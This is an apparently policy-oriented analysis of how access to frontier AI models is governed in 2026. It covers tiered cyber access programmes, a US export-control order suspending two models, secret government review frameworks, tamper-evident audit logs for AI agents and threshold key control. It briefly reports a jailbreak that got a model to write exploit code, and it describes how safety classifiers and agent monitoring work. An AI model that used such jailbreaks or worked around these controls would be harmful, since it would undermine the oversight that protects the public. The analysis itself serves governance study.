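All the other controls depend on withholding the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards, so a developer that publishes them gives up control over who uses the model. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the weights of their strongest models. Users send requests to the company, or to a cloud provider such as Amazon that hosts the model, and receive only the answers. The company can therefore refuse a request or cut off a user at any time.

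An identity check ties an account to a real person or firm. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, individual security professionals who want fewer restrictions must show a passport or other government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an outside firm, Persona, contacts the applicant to verify the business, and OpenAI then checks whether the applicant is eligible and suitable.

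A regional block refuses requests from certain countries, usually based on the network address or the country of the payment card. A user can often get around an address check with a virtual private network, which relays traffic through another country. Even when a block works, it identifies only people's location, which may not match their nationality.

A company can also give different users the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected security teams. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the public version's classifiers block clearly dangerous requests, such as writing a complete attack, and ambiguous ones, such as hunting for security flaws. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A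 small trick that gets past the classifiers will probably unlock only something in that margin. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and accepted that the classifiers would block more legitimate work.

Tiers combine these controls, so that users who pass more checks face fewer refusals.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
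| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Identity or business check; decision usually within two days |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Evidence of security work, staff background checks; up to 75 users |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Testing power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers | Review with the US government; up to 25 users |
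| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals on some general models, for defensive work | Identity check; individuals also need a physical security key |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on newer models, plus specialised cyber models | Separate approval and stronger verification |

A user's access depends on the model as well as the tier. In November 2026, a Daybreak Blue member got fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but faced the ordinary safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Even a Red member needed further approval for GPT-6 Cyber, according to OpenAI. OpenAI can therefore tighten access by changing one model's rules, without removing anyone from a tier.

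### Lists that companies wrote

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 because Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It wanted defenders to fix such flaws before attackers had similar models, and offered up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June and said that a successful attack on any of their code could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

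The list also overlapped with Anthropic's business. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners, and all three sell access to Claude through their cloud services. Any sensible list of companies that maintain critical software would include them, so the overlap doesn't show that Anthropic chose badly. But by June the list had room for only about 200 organisations, while Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

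OpenAI's Daybreak works more like an application process. OpenAI looks at identity, risk, intended use, and the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". It says a commercial contract doesn't guarantee a place, which counts against the suspicion that companies simply sell access. But the ecosystem criterion probably favours well-known firms, because small ones will find it harder to show they meet it.

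Rejected applicants have few options. Anthropic lets them reapply after seven days, ideally with better evidence. It can also narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A business that thinks OpenAI has misjudged its eligibility can send a correction request to its account team. Neither company's rules mention an outside appeal. A rejected customer can try the other company, but that option was of little use in April, when Anthropic believed no other developer had a model like Mythos Preview.

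### The order of 12 June

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter on 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, calls this the first known use of US export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

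Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig explains that checking is difficult partly because many people use a model through other software. If a sales team in Chicago uses a customer database with Claude built in, Anthropic receives the request from the database company and cannot tell whether an American or a Canadian typed it. A regional block wouldn't help, because it would let through the Canadian in Chicago and might stop an American in Toronto.

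According to Mayer Brown, the letter relied on two powers. The department can set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for that worry, but knows of no precedent for using it to justify a licence requirement covering every foreigner in the world.

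The order also treated using a model over the internet as an export. BIS had taken the opposite view of cloud software in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, which were still on its website. A bill pending in Congress would give BIS authority over remote access, and Mayer Brown takes this as a sign that BIS didn't already have it. Both points would help Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the order.

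#### The reasons for it

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the administration said it feared hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or trick them into ignoring their safeguards. The evidence came from Amazon, whose researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

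Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. It gave the same tasks to other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own small Haiku 4.5, and reports that all of them could produce the same exploit code. The company had an obvious interest in that result. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

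The jailbreak explains the restriction on Fable 5 better than the one on Mythos 5, because the security teams using Mythos 5 already had access to its hacking abilities without a jailbreak. The government may have worried more broadly that foreigners had those abilities at all. Other motives are possible. Bove cites a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive had resisted. The order also came during the company's dispute with the Department of War, though the timing alone doesn't show that it was a punishment.

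In its statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process that Congress had set out in law. It argued that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Since no company can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

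#### Who came back first

The letter of 26 June exempted foreign employees of both Anthropic and the listed partners. Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, report that the list included government agencies as well as major companies. The letter covered only Mythos 5, so for four days the listed institutions could use the version with fewer safeguards while nobody could use the more heavily protected public version. That makes sense if officials trusted the chosen users more than they trusted the safeguards.

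The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for its tests.

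Bove's description of the result as a return to the situation before the order was true for the public, but not for everyone in Glasswing. On 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government to expand access to Mythos 5 for its other partners at home and abroad. The export controls no longer applied, but the company apparently still wanted the government's agreement.

### From an order to a request

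OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but the government asked it to start with a small group. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, quotes chief executive Sam Altman calling this "bad news". It also cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. That was 12 days after the request, whereas Anthropic's order was removed after 18 days. OpenAI probably took the request more seriously than it would have in May, because it had just seen what happened to its rival Anthropic.

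On 17 July CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the White House was now choosing which companies could use new frontier models. A repost of the story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), includes a White House official's reply that the White House doesn't provide approvals for private companies' AI releases. Constantin (2026) writes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak needed government approval, and that the White House called participation voluntary.

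Both accounts could be accurate, because choosing who gets early access to a model is different from approving its release, and the official denied only the latter. That denial is harder to reconcile with the approval of GPT-5.6. A company's cooperation can also be legally voluntary even if it fears the consequences of refusing.

#### The unpublished framework

An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary review of "covered frontier models", which the government would identify through classified tests. A company could let officials examine a new model for up to 30 days before its trusted partners received it. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and that the final order explicitly ruled out a mandatory licence. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export law to require a licence for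 Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The administration finished the detailed framework in early August and showed it to selected companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it limited employees' access to a model during the review, required secure storage and detailed access logs, and assigned the review to officials from several parts of the administration. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework left out open models. The White House did not plan to publish it, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) pointed out that companies outside the process, researchers and allies would have to guess how it worked.

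The administration also did not publish its criteria for trusted partners, the organisations that get new models before the public does. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* calls membership one of the "hottest tickets in corporate America". Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that Theresa Payton, a chief information officer under President George W. Bush, said nobody had a great understanding of what would put a model "in the penalty box".

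In September a coalition from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only big companies had read it, and that the preview largely left out open-source developers. A company that knows the rules can design its next model to pass the review, while a smaller rival may learn them only when officials object.

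The framework was still secret on 13 October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, listed some things outsiders didn't know, including which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing them with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent assessments.

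#### Wider access, with officials at the top

Access to the models meanwhile became much easier. In April, only about 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview. In August, Anthropic extended Mythos 5's cyber abilities to more defenders, partly through other security companies' products, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Anthropic opened the three tiers on 6 October. By early December, an independent researcher with an ordinary paid subscription could apply for Defense Access to use Mythos 5.2 for security work, with a decision usually due in two days.

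Glasswing's members moved into Specialized Access, the highest tier. Anthropic now reviews every application for that tier "in collaboration with the US government". Its rules don't cover who decides if the two disagree. The government thus regularly helps choose users for the most dangerous work, while Anthropic handles the much larger number of applications for lower tiers.

### Comparing the lists

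| | Anthropic's list, April to early June | Commerce Department's list, 26 June | Anthropic's tiers, early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who got in | About 200 organisations, in many countries | More than 100 US institutions | Organisations and individuals that pass the checks |
| Who was left out | Most security teams and nearly all individuals | Foreign organisations, and US ones not on the list | Applicants without enough evidence; individuals, from the top two tiers |
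| Reason given | An attack on their code could be catastrophic | National security; members defend critical infrastructure | Evidence of legitimate security work |
| Options after a refusal | No announced appeal | No announced appeal for customers; Anthropic could seek a licence or sue | Reapply after seven days |

Testing for neutrality also requires knowing what would have happened without the mechanism. If Anthropic couldn't have chosen its users in April, it would presumably have kept Mythos Preview to itself, because it thought general release was too dangerous. When the government's order came in June, Anthropic couldn't sort people by nationality, so nobody got Mythos 5. A workable list therefore probably raised the number of outside organisations with access from zero to about 200 under Anthropic and a little over 100 under the Commerce Department.

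By that measure the mechanism was not neutral in effect. It most clearly disadvantaged foreign organisations, which Anthropic had included and the June list did not. It is much less clear whether American organisations lost anything, because Anthropic hasn't said how many of its 200 were American. If about 100 were, the change may have made little difference to the number of American defenders with access.

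Much stayed the same in June. Anthropic still owned and operated the model. Both lists favoured large institutions that defend important systems, and outsiders had no right to a hearing under either one. A security engineer at an American bank on both lists might have noticed only a two-week interruption.

#### Why the comparison is rough

The two lists were for different models. Anthropic chose most of its partners for Mythos Preview, while officials chose theirs for Mythos 5, an upgrade with stronger hacking abilities, so a careful company might also have started with a shorter list for the newer model. The June list was a formal legal limit for only four days, so it may have been a first step in a negotiation rather than a considered view of who should have access.

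Anthropic never decided its list entirely on its own, either. The White House had objected to one expansion in the spring, and Anthropic said the larger one in June followed weeks of close work with its partners and the government. Before the order, it had also planned to deploy Mythos 5 "in collaboration with the US government." The order turned strong official influence into legal command, which is a smaller change than imposing state control on a company that had been choosing freely.

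Several other things changed at the same time. Rival models improved, so keeping one model from foreigners gave less protection each month. Customers complained about losing a product they had built into their work. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and Bove suggests that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the sale. Any of these might explain part of the settlement in late June or the wider access that followed, so the growth in access since then cannot show that government involvement broadened the access lists. Nor does the June shutdown show what the government would do with better information about users.

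### What a nationality check would change

The June order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic couldn't carry it out precisely, so it also cut off American companies and federal agencies. This caused political trouble for the government, because many influential people now had a reason to want the order lifted.

If Anthropic had been able to check every user's nationality, Americans would have kept both models on 12 June, and hospitals and banks in the United States could have gone on fixing their software. Foreign users would still have lost access, and they would have had fewer American allies. Nationality checks would have reduced the harm on the first day but also removed one of the main pressures to lift the order, which might then have lasted months.

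Anthropic has since built part of such a mechanism. To keep out criminals, it collects identity documents from individual members of its cyber programme. The programme's rules don't mention sorting people by citizenship, but a passport shows nationality, though a driving licence usually doesn't. If the government issued a similar order now, Anthropic could probably separate some of its users by nationality much faster than in June. It would still struggle to do this for people who reach the model through a company account or another firm's software.

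### Two kinds of gatekeeper

The best argument for leaving the list to a company is that the company knows its model and its customers. Anthropic could see which flaws Mythos Preview was finding and could invite a foreign software maker whose code American hospitals used. A government list confined to US institutions would miss that maker, even though Americans would suffer if attackers got into its code. Customers can also switch once a rival has a comparable model, which puts some pressure on a company to choose fairly.

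But Anthropic's users, and the people whose security depends on those users, cannot vote out its managers. A company will also be tempted to favour large customers and suppliers, and it has little reason to give access to a firm that might embarrass it. If its access list leaves out a town's water company and criminals hack the pumps, the residents suffer most of the harm.

The best argument for state control is that the state can weigh dangers to people who aren't customers of any developer. It has intelligence about foreign hackers that no company can see, and it can apply one standard to every developer. Anthropic might refuse a customer that OpenAI then accepts, but a common rule would cover both. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done something similar.

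Officials could use access controls to do political favours. In the same article's hypothetical examples, officials secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election while refusing the Democrats, or delay a company's model to help a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The article doesn't show that either has happened, but outsiders cannot rule them out while the criteria are secret. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, raises the concern that decisions about who may use these models are quietly moving out of open politics.

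Foreign governments have a further complaint because their citizens cannot vote in American elections. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should take part in the process rather than have something "imposed" on them. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) notes that the EU had joined a US-led effort to secure AI supply chains in the same period that Washington was restricting EU access to the models.

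A state's main advantage over a company is that voters can remove the people in charge, but voters can judge an access list only if they know what is on it. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic also wants rules in law that apply equally to all frontier developers. Published criteria would let a rejected applicant compare itself with those who got in, though they wouldn't prevent favouritism. At present, an organisation denied Specialized Access may not know whether Anthropic or an official turned it down.

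## Audit logs

If Anthropic logged its refusals of Specialized Access and let each rejected organisation read its entry, the organisation could learn who had refused it. An audit log can therefore give outsiders information about the principal, which the other three mechanisms rarely do, but it can also help the principal watch everyone else.

### What goes into a log

Logging matters most for AI agents, which can take thousands of actions with nobody watching. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a prototype that records eight things about each action. If a bank's coding agent deleted a customer database, the entry would contain:

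- the action the model proposed;
- the safety rules that checked the proposal, and their verdicts;
- the person who approved it, if anyone did;
- the exact command that ran;
- what changed as a result;
- the documents and data the agent had drawn on, and whether it was working on a test system or a live one;
- the versions of the software involved;
- any other agent that had asked for the work, and what it had authority to request.

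An investigator could then tell whether the agent had acted without approval or an employee had approved the wrong command. The prototype leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because some AI companies may forbid customers to log it.

A chat history is a user record. It is mostly about the user, and a company keeps it mainly so that the user can return to the conversation. A list of the employees who opened that chat is an audit log, which is about people who have power over the user. Either record can also serve the other's purpose, since a court can use chats to check what a model produced, and the police can use an audit log to find a user.

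Whom a log serves depends largely on four choices.

| Choice | Helps outsiders check the principal | Helps the principal watch others |
|---|---|---|
| What to record | The principal's commands and who approved them | Users' names and what they asked |
| How long to keep it | Until auditors and courts have had time to act | Indefinitely |
| Who can read it | A judge, a regulator or the person affected | Only the principal |
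| Who can alter or delete it | Nobody, without leaving a trace | The principal |

### How to make tampering visible

The operator of a log often has the most to gain from changing it. Cryptography can let other people detect a change, but it can't stop the operator from editing its own files.

The method uses a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from data. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte hash whether the data is one word or a whole library. Changing a single comma gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

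Suppose a log has four entries, A, B, C and D.

1. The computer hashes each entry separately.
2. It joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the result, then does the same for C and D.
3. It joins those two new hashes and hashes them again. The final hash is the root, and the whole structure is called a Merkle tree.
4. The operator publishes the root somewhere it cannot later change, such as a newspaper or a public blockchain.

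An auditor can check entry C without learning anything about what the other entries contain. The auditor hashes C, joins the result to the hash of D and hashes the pair, then joins that to the combined hash of A and B and hashes once more. If the final hash matches the published root, C was in the log when the operator published the root and nobody has changed it since.

The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree. A tree with 20 levels holds up to 1,048,576 entries, so 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in all, are enough to prove that an entry is in the log. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash.

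Bindschaedler and colleagues also put the previous entry's hash inside each new entry, which fixes the order of the entries. In tests on simulated agents, their system caught every edited, deleted or reordered entry and every attempt to show different people different versions of the log, with no false alarms. Each action took about 48 millionths of a second longer, and publishing a root after every 100 actions cost $2.30 per 100,000 actions. Expense is therefore a poor excuse for leaving out tamper evidence. The researchers recommend a public blockchain mainly for parties with no intermediary they both trust, since others may find an agreed timestamping service cheaper and simpler.

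### What the hashes do not prove

A valid proof shows that an entry hasn't changed since it was logged, but not that the entry was true or that the operator logged everything. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. If an official telephones an engineer to ask for a list of strikers, the request leaves no trace unless the engineer records it. Once an intruder controls the computer that writes the log, only the entries covered by earlier roots are safe.

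Receipts can expose some omissions from a log. Websites use digital certificates to prove their identity, and public logs record the certificates so that anyone can look for false ones. Under the technical standard, RFC Editor's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a log issues a signed timestamp as a receipt, which promises that the certificate will be included. If the log can't later prove that the certificate is there, that is evidence that it isn't working properly. According to *Right to History* (2026), which proposes similar logs for AI agents, this system now protects billions of certificates.

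An AI company could likewise give a rejected applicant a signed receipt for the decision. If the log entry later disappeared, the applicant could prove it should be there. This works only for people who know that something happened. Someone whose chats an official has secretly searched has no receipt.

Tamper-evident logs also need someone to check them. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach assume that the logger may be dishonest and rely on auditors to challenge it. The logger must prove that particular entries are still there and that the current log is consistent with earlier versions. Even with sound cryptography, an operator can rewrite the log without being caught if nobody ever asks for these proofs.

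### When a log restrains its principal

A log of the principal's own commands lets other people see what the principal has ordered, whereas a chip register, a kill switch and an access list usually give the principal more knowledge of other people or more power over them. Such a log can deter even an unscrupulous official by making detection more likely, as the judges' log did in the earlier invented example.

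Outsiders can detect improper searches without reading every log entry. Suppose a government office searches an AI company's chats 1,000 times a year, and 10 of the searches are improper. An auditor who examines 50 searches at random has about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 10, and examining 200 raises the chance to about 89 per cent. The auditor must be able to recognise an improper search, so an entry that gives only "investigation" as the reason would be useless.

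Audit logs may also benefit an honest principal. *AUDITA* (2026), which proposes a way to trace harm caused by groups of AI agents, describes an earlier system called PeerReview. In that system, computers sign every message into a tamper-evident log, which witnesses check. The log links any fault the witnesses detect to the computer responsible, and it can always be used to disprove a false accusation against a computer that behaved correctly. Similarly, a company that had refused an improper order could use a log to prove its refusal, provided the log included the order.

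Audit logs can hold a principal accountable only if people it does not control can read them. If only the principal can read the log, recording more of what users do just makes users easier to watch. A new government might keep the whole log but dismiss the judges who used to read it. It might also leave the judges in place and ignore their findings, since keeping a log does not enforce any penalty. Logs are therefore most useful against a principal that courts, voters or customers can still punish.

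Outside readers can also do harm. A regulator that reads millions of chats to check on a company is watching millions of people. It would usually be better for the regulator to read the company's commands first and open individual chats only when a command looks suspicious.

### Logs that European law will require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" (quoted in AgenticRail's *EU AI Act August 2026*). High-risk uses include ranking job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. Companies that build these systems and organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

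These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit, now begin on 2 December 2027. Those for other high-risk systems, such as AI safety components in regulated products, begin in 2028.

Six months may be too short for some of the people the logs should protect. Suppose a company's AI system rejects a job applicant in January 2028, and in September she learns that it has been rejecting most women. If the company kept its logs only for the minimum period, it will have deleted hers in July. Regulators can ask for the logs, but the Act does not give the applicant a direct right to read them. She can ask for an explanation of the decision, and data protection law may entitle her to her own data.

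Article 12 does not require hashes or published roots either, so a company could comply with a log that its own staff could edit. *AUDITA* mentions a draft internet standard for agents' logs that would chain the entries with hashes and match them to the Act's requirements.

### A log that its maker cannot read

A monitor in Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, which Anthropic cannot read. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explains that the monitor cannot intervene or change the model's behaviour. If anyone at the Defense Department breached Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans, the evidence would presumably be in systems run by the department or its contractors.

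There are good reasons not to let Anthropic read the logs, since even a list of scores might reveal when an operation was under way. But the department could send a root to a congressional committee every day without revealing anything about the prompts. If the committee later investigated, investigators with security clearance could read selected entries and confirm that nobody had rewritten them. Scores alone would not be enough for an investigation, because investigators would also need to know who had used the model and what for.

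### Records that a regulator demands

A state can read a company's records without taking over the system that produces them. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed both companies. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) cites a source who said each subpoena is more than 50 pages long. The subpoenas cover documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies.

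As far as is publicly known, the FTC has asked about the companies' conduct but has not asked for their users' chats, so its investigation is closer to an audit than to surveillance. The investigation also shows why tamper evidence is useful. If a company had published the roots of its incident log before the investigation began in the summer, the FTC could check that nobody had edited the entries since they were published. Without those roots, it has to rely more on the company's word, on witnesses and on the legal penalties for destroying evidence.

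The FTC's power to demand records can also put pressure on a company. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October, the day the company was pitching its share offering to investors. Anthropic was then in a legal fight with the administration, but the timing is weak evidence of retaliation, especially since OpenAI had received a similar demand for documents.

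### Chats that a court wanted

A court can change how long a company keeps its records without changing who owns the company. The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023 for training its models on the newspaper's articles, and wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence of what the models had learned to reproduce. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output data it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI called the order an "overreach", according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. It covered chats that users had marked for deletion, according to *OpenAI must continue retaining ChatGPT conversation logs, US judge affirms* (Rubenfeld and Whitford, 2025).

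That summer, someone who deleted a ChatGPT conversation about a divorce might reasonably have expected it to disappear, but OpenAI kept it because of a copyright dispute unrelated to the user. The newspapers in that dispute, however, could not prove what ChatGPT had told people if OpenAI deleted the only copies.

The parties later agreed to end the general duty as of 26 September 2025. Under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI kept most of the data it had saved while the temporary order was in force, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep saving chats from accounts linked to dozens of websites that the newspapers had named.

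The court then required OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that OpenAI had offered to search for conversations involving the plaintiffs' work and supply only those, but Wang rejected this and Stein upheld her decision. Wang found that court orders and OpenAI's removal of identifying details protected users' privacy well enough. These measures lower the risk a good deal, though removing a name may not disguise someone who has described an unusual job and a small town.

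Letting OpenAI run the search would have exposed far fewer users, but the newspapers would have had to trust their opponent to search properly. They have since come to trust it even less. In July 2026 they asked the court to punish OpenAI for "hiding and destroying evidence", in the words of a lawyer quoted in ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, they accuse the company of deleting chat logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search them. A tamper-evident log of deletions, with the reason for each, would have made these allegations easier to prove or refute.

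### Chats that a bankrupt company sold

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, some of which present themselves as therapists or doctors. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its platform up for auction. In November, attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. Users' chats included discussions of self-harm and eating disorders, and each chat was linked to the user's profile and IP address.

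The sale also included the risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. These scores are closer to a safety log than the chats, which are user records. A score that prompted staff to help a suicidal user could, under a new owner, help an advertiser find people who were easy to manipulate. There is no evidence that the buyer plans to do this.

The buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, is backed by a New York investment firm. It was set up on 13 November and signed a contract three days later. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, found that Character.AI's privacy promises would lapse when the sale closed, and that the buyer had not committed to any privacy rules after that. The contract also required a court order letting the data move without anyone's further consent. Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that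 it did not sell personal information for money.

The company disputes that it is selling data to a data buyer. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that the buyer bid over $32 million and will keep the service running, so existing users need their chats to transfer too. That is a fair point, since many would be upset to lose years of conversations. It also says that the buyer is committed to high privacy standards and will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. This removes the most serious objection, as long as the company knows which users are children.

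The sale was not final on 5 December. The court had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete the sale around the end of the month. The judge could still attach conditions, such as requiring the buyer to follow the old privacy policy. Asking each adult user to choose between transfer and deletion would protect users better, but people who had stopped using the service might never reply, and the court would have to decide whether to treat no reply as a choice of transfer or deletion.

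### How long to keep a record

Longer retention helps both investigators and later owners. If chats arrive at a steady rate, a company that keeps them for 360 days will have 12 times as many to hand over to a new owner as one that keeps them for 30. But an investigator who learns of an abuse three months later will no longer find chats from that time at the company with the 30-day limit.

A single time limit for both chats and search records is therefore a poor compromise. A company could delete most chats after a month and keep the record of its own staff's searches for several years. Old search records might embarrass or incriminate the staff, but they would reveal much less about customers than the chats would, as long as each entry identified the customer by a code and did not copy the chat. The same rule would suit a government's searches, where there is a stronger case for keeping records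 for years because abuses may come to light only after an election.

A company can also delete a chat and keep its hash. A user who saved a copy can later prove that it is genuine, while a new owner of the company has only the 32-byte hash and can learn nothing about the conversation from it. The company must mix a random number into each chat before hashing it, and give that number to the user. Otherwise someone could guess a short message, hash the guess and see whether it matched. The hash doesn't help an investigator if the user kept no copy.

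Encryption can limit what a reader sees without deleting the record. In the system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, each entry has its own key, so an auditor looking into three entries out of a thousand can receive just those three keys. But the operator can derive every key from one master secret. A court could demand the key to a whole batch of entries, and a company that bought the operator would also get the master secret.

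If each user held the only key to their own chats, someone who bought the company couldn't read them. But Character.AI would then have found it much harder to notice when a child was talking about suicide, unless it scored each message for risk before encrypting it. It could delete the score once staff had dealt with the danger, but it would then have little evidence to show a regulator who asked whether staff had acted.

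## Control shared among several parties

Engineers could divide the key to users' chats among several parties so that none of them can use it alone, instead of giving the only key to the company or to each user. They could do the same with a chip's off-switch. If no single party directs a mechanism, the identity of each party should matter less. The arithmetic supports this, but only if the parties decide separately. The group directing the mechanism is also a principal, with its own budget and staff, and its members may all want something that outsiders do not.

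### How threshold approval works

Under threshold approval, an order takes effect only if at least k of n keyholders approve it. In a simple version, a chip stores the public keys of five parties and counts the valid signatures on each order. If the rule is three of five, the chip rejects an order with two valid signatures and carries out one with three, whoever the three signers are. The mechanism is therefore still neutral in operation.

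Suppose each of five keyholders has a 10 per cent chance of backing an abusive order, such as shutting down a newspaper's computers, and a 90 per cent chance of backing a justified one, such as stopping a model that is attacking hospitals. If they decide independently, and p is the chance that each says yes, the chance that an order passes is:

P = Σ C(n,i) pⁱ (1−p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, adding up every i from k to n

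C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i keyholders out of n. Under a three-key rule, exactly three of the five keyholders can back the abusive order in ten ways, which gives 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81 per cent. Adding the chances that four or all five back it brings the total to 0.86 per cent.

| Keys needed | Abusive order passes | Justified order fails | Abusive order passes if one keyholder always backs abuse |
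|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% | 100% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% | 34% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% | 5.2% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% | 0.4% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% | 0.01% |

The last column shows what happens after one member elects a ruthless government. If that government held the only key, the chance of abuse would rise from 10 per cent to 100 per cent. Under the three-key rule it rises from 0.86 per cent to 5.2 per cent, so the change of principal matters far less. The chance reaches 27 per cent if two of the five keyholders turn ruthless.

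Requiring all five keys almost rules out abuse but blocks 41 per cent of justified orders. That trade-off might be acceptable for an order that destroys chips permanently, but not for one that pauses a dangerous model for an hour.

The number of parties needed to shut down a chip also depends on whether it stops or keeps running when nobody signs. Aarne and Petrie suggest chips that need a regular licence from any one of several major states. A single signature keeps such a chip running, so if there are five states, all five must refuse to sign before it stops.

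### Why independence matters more than the number of keys

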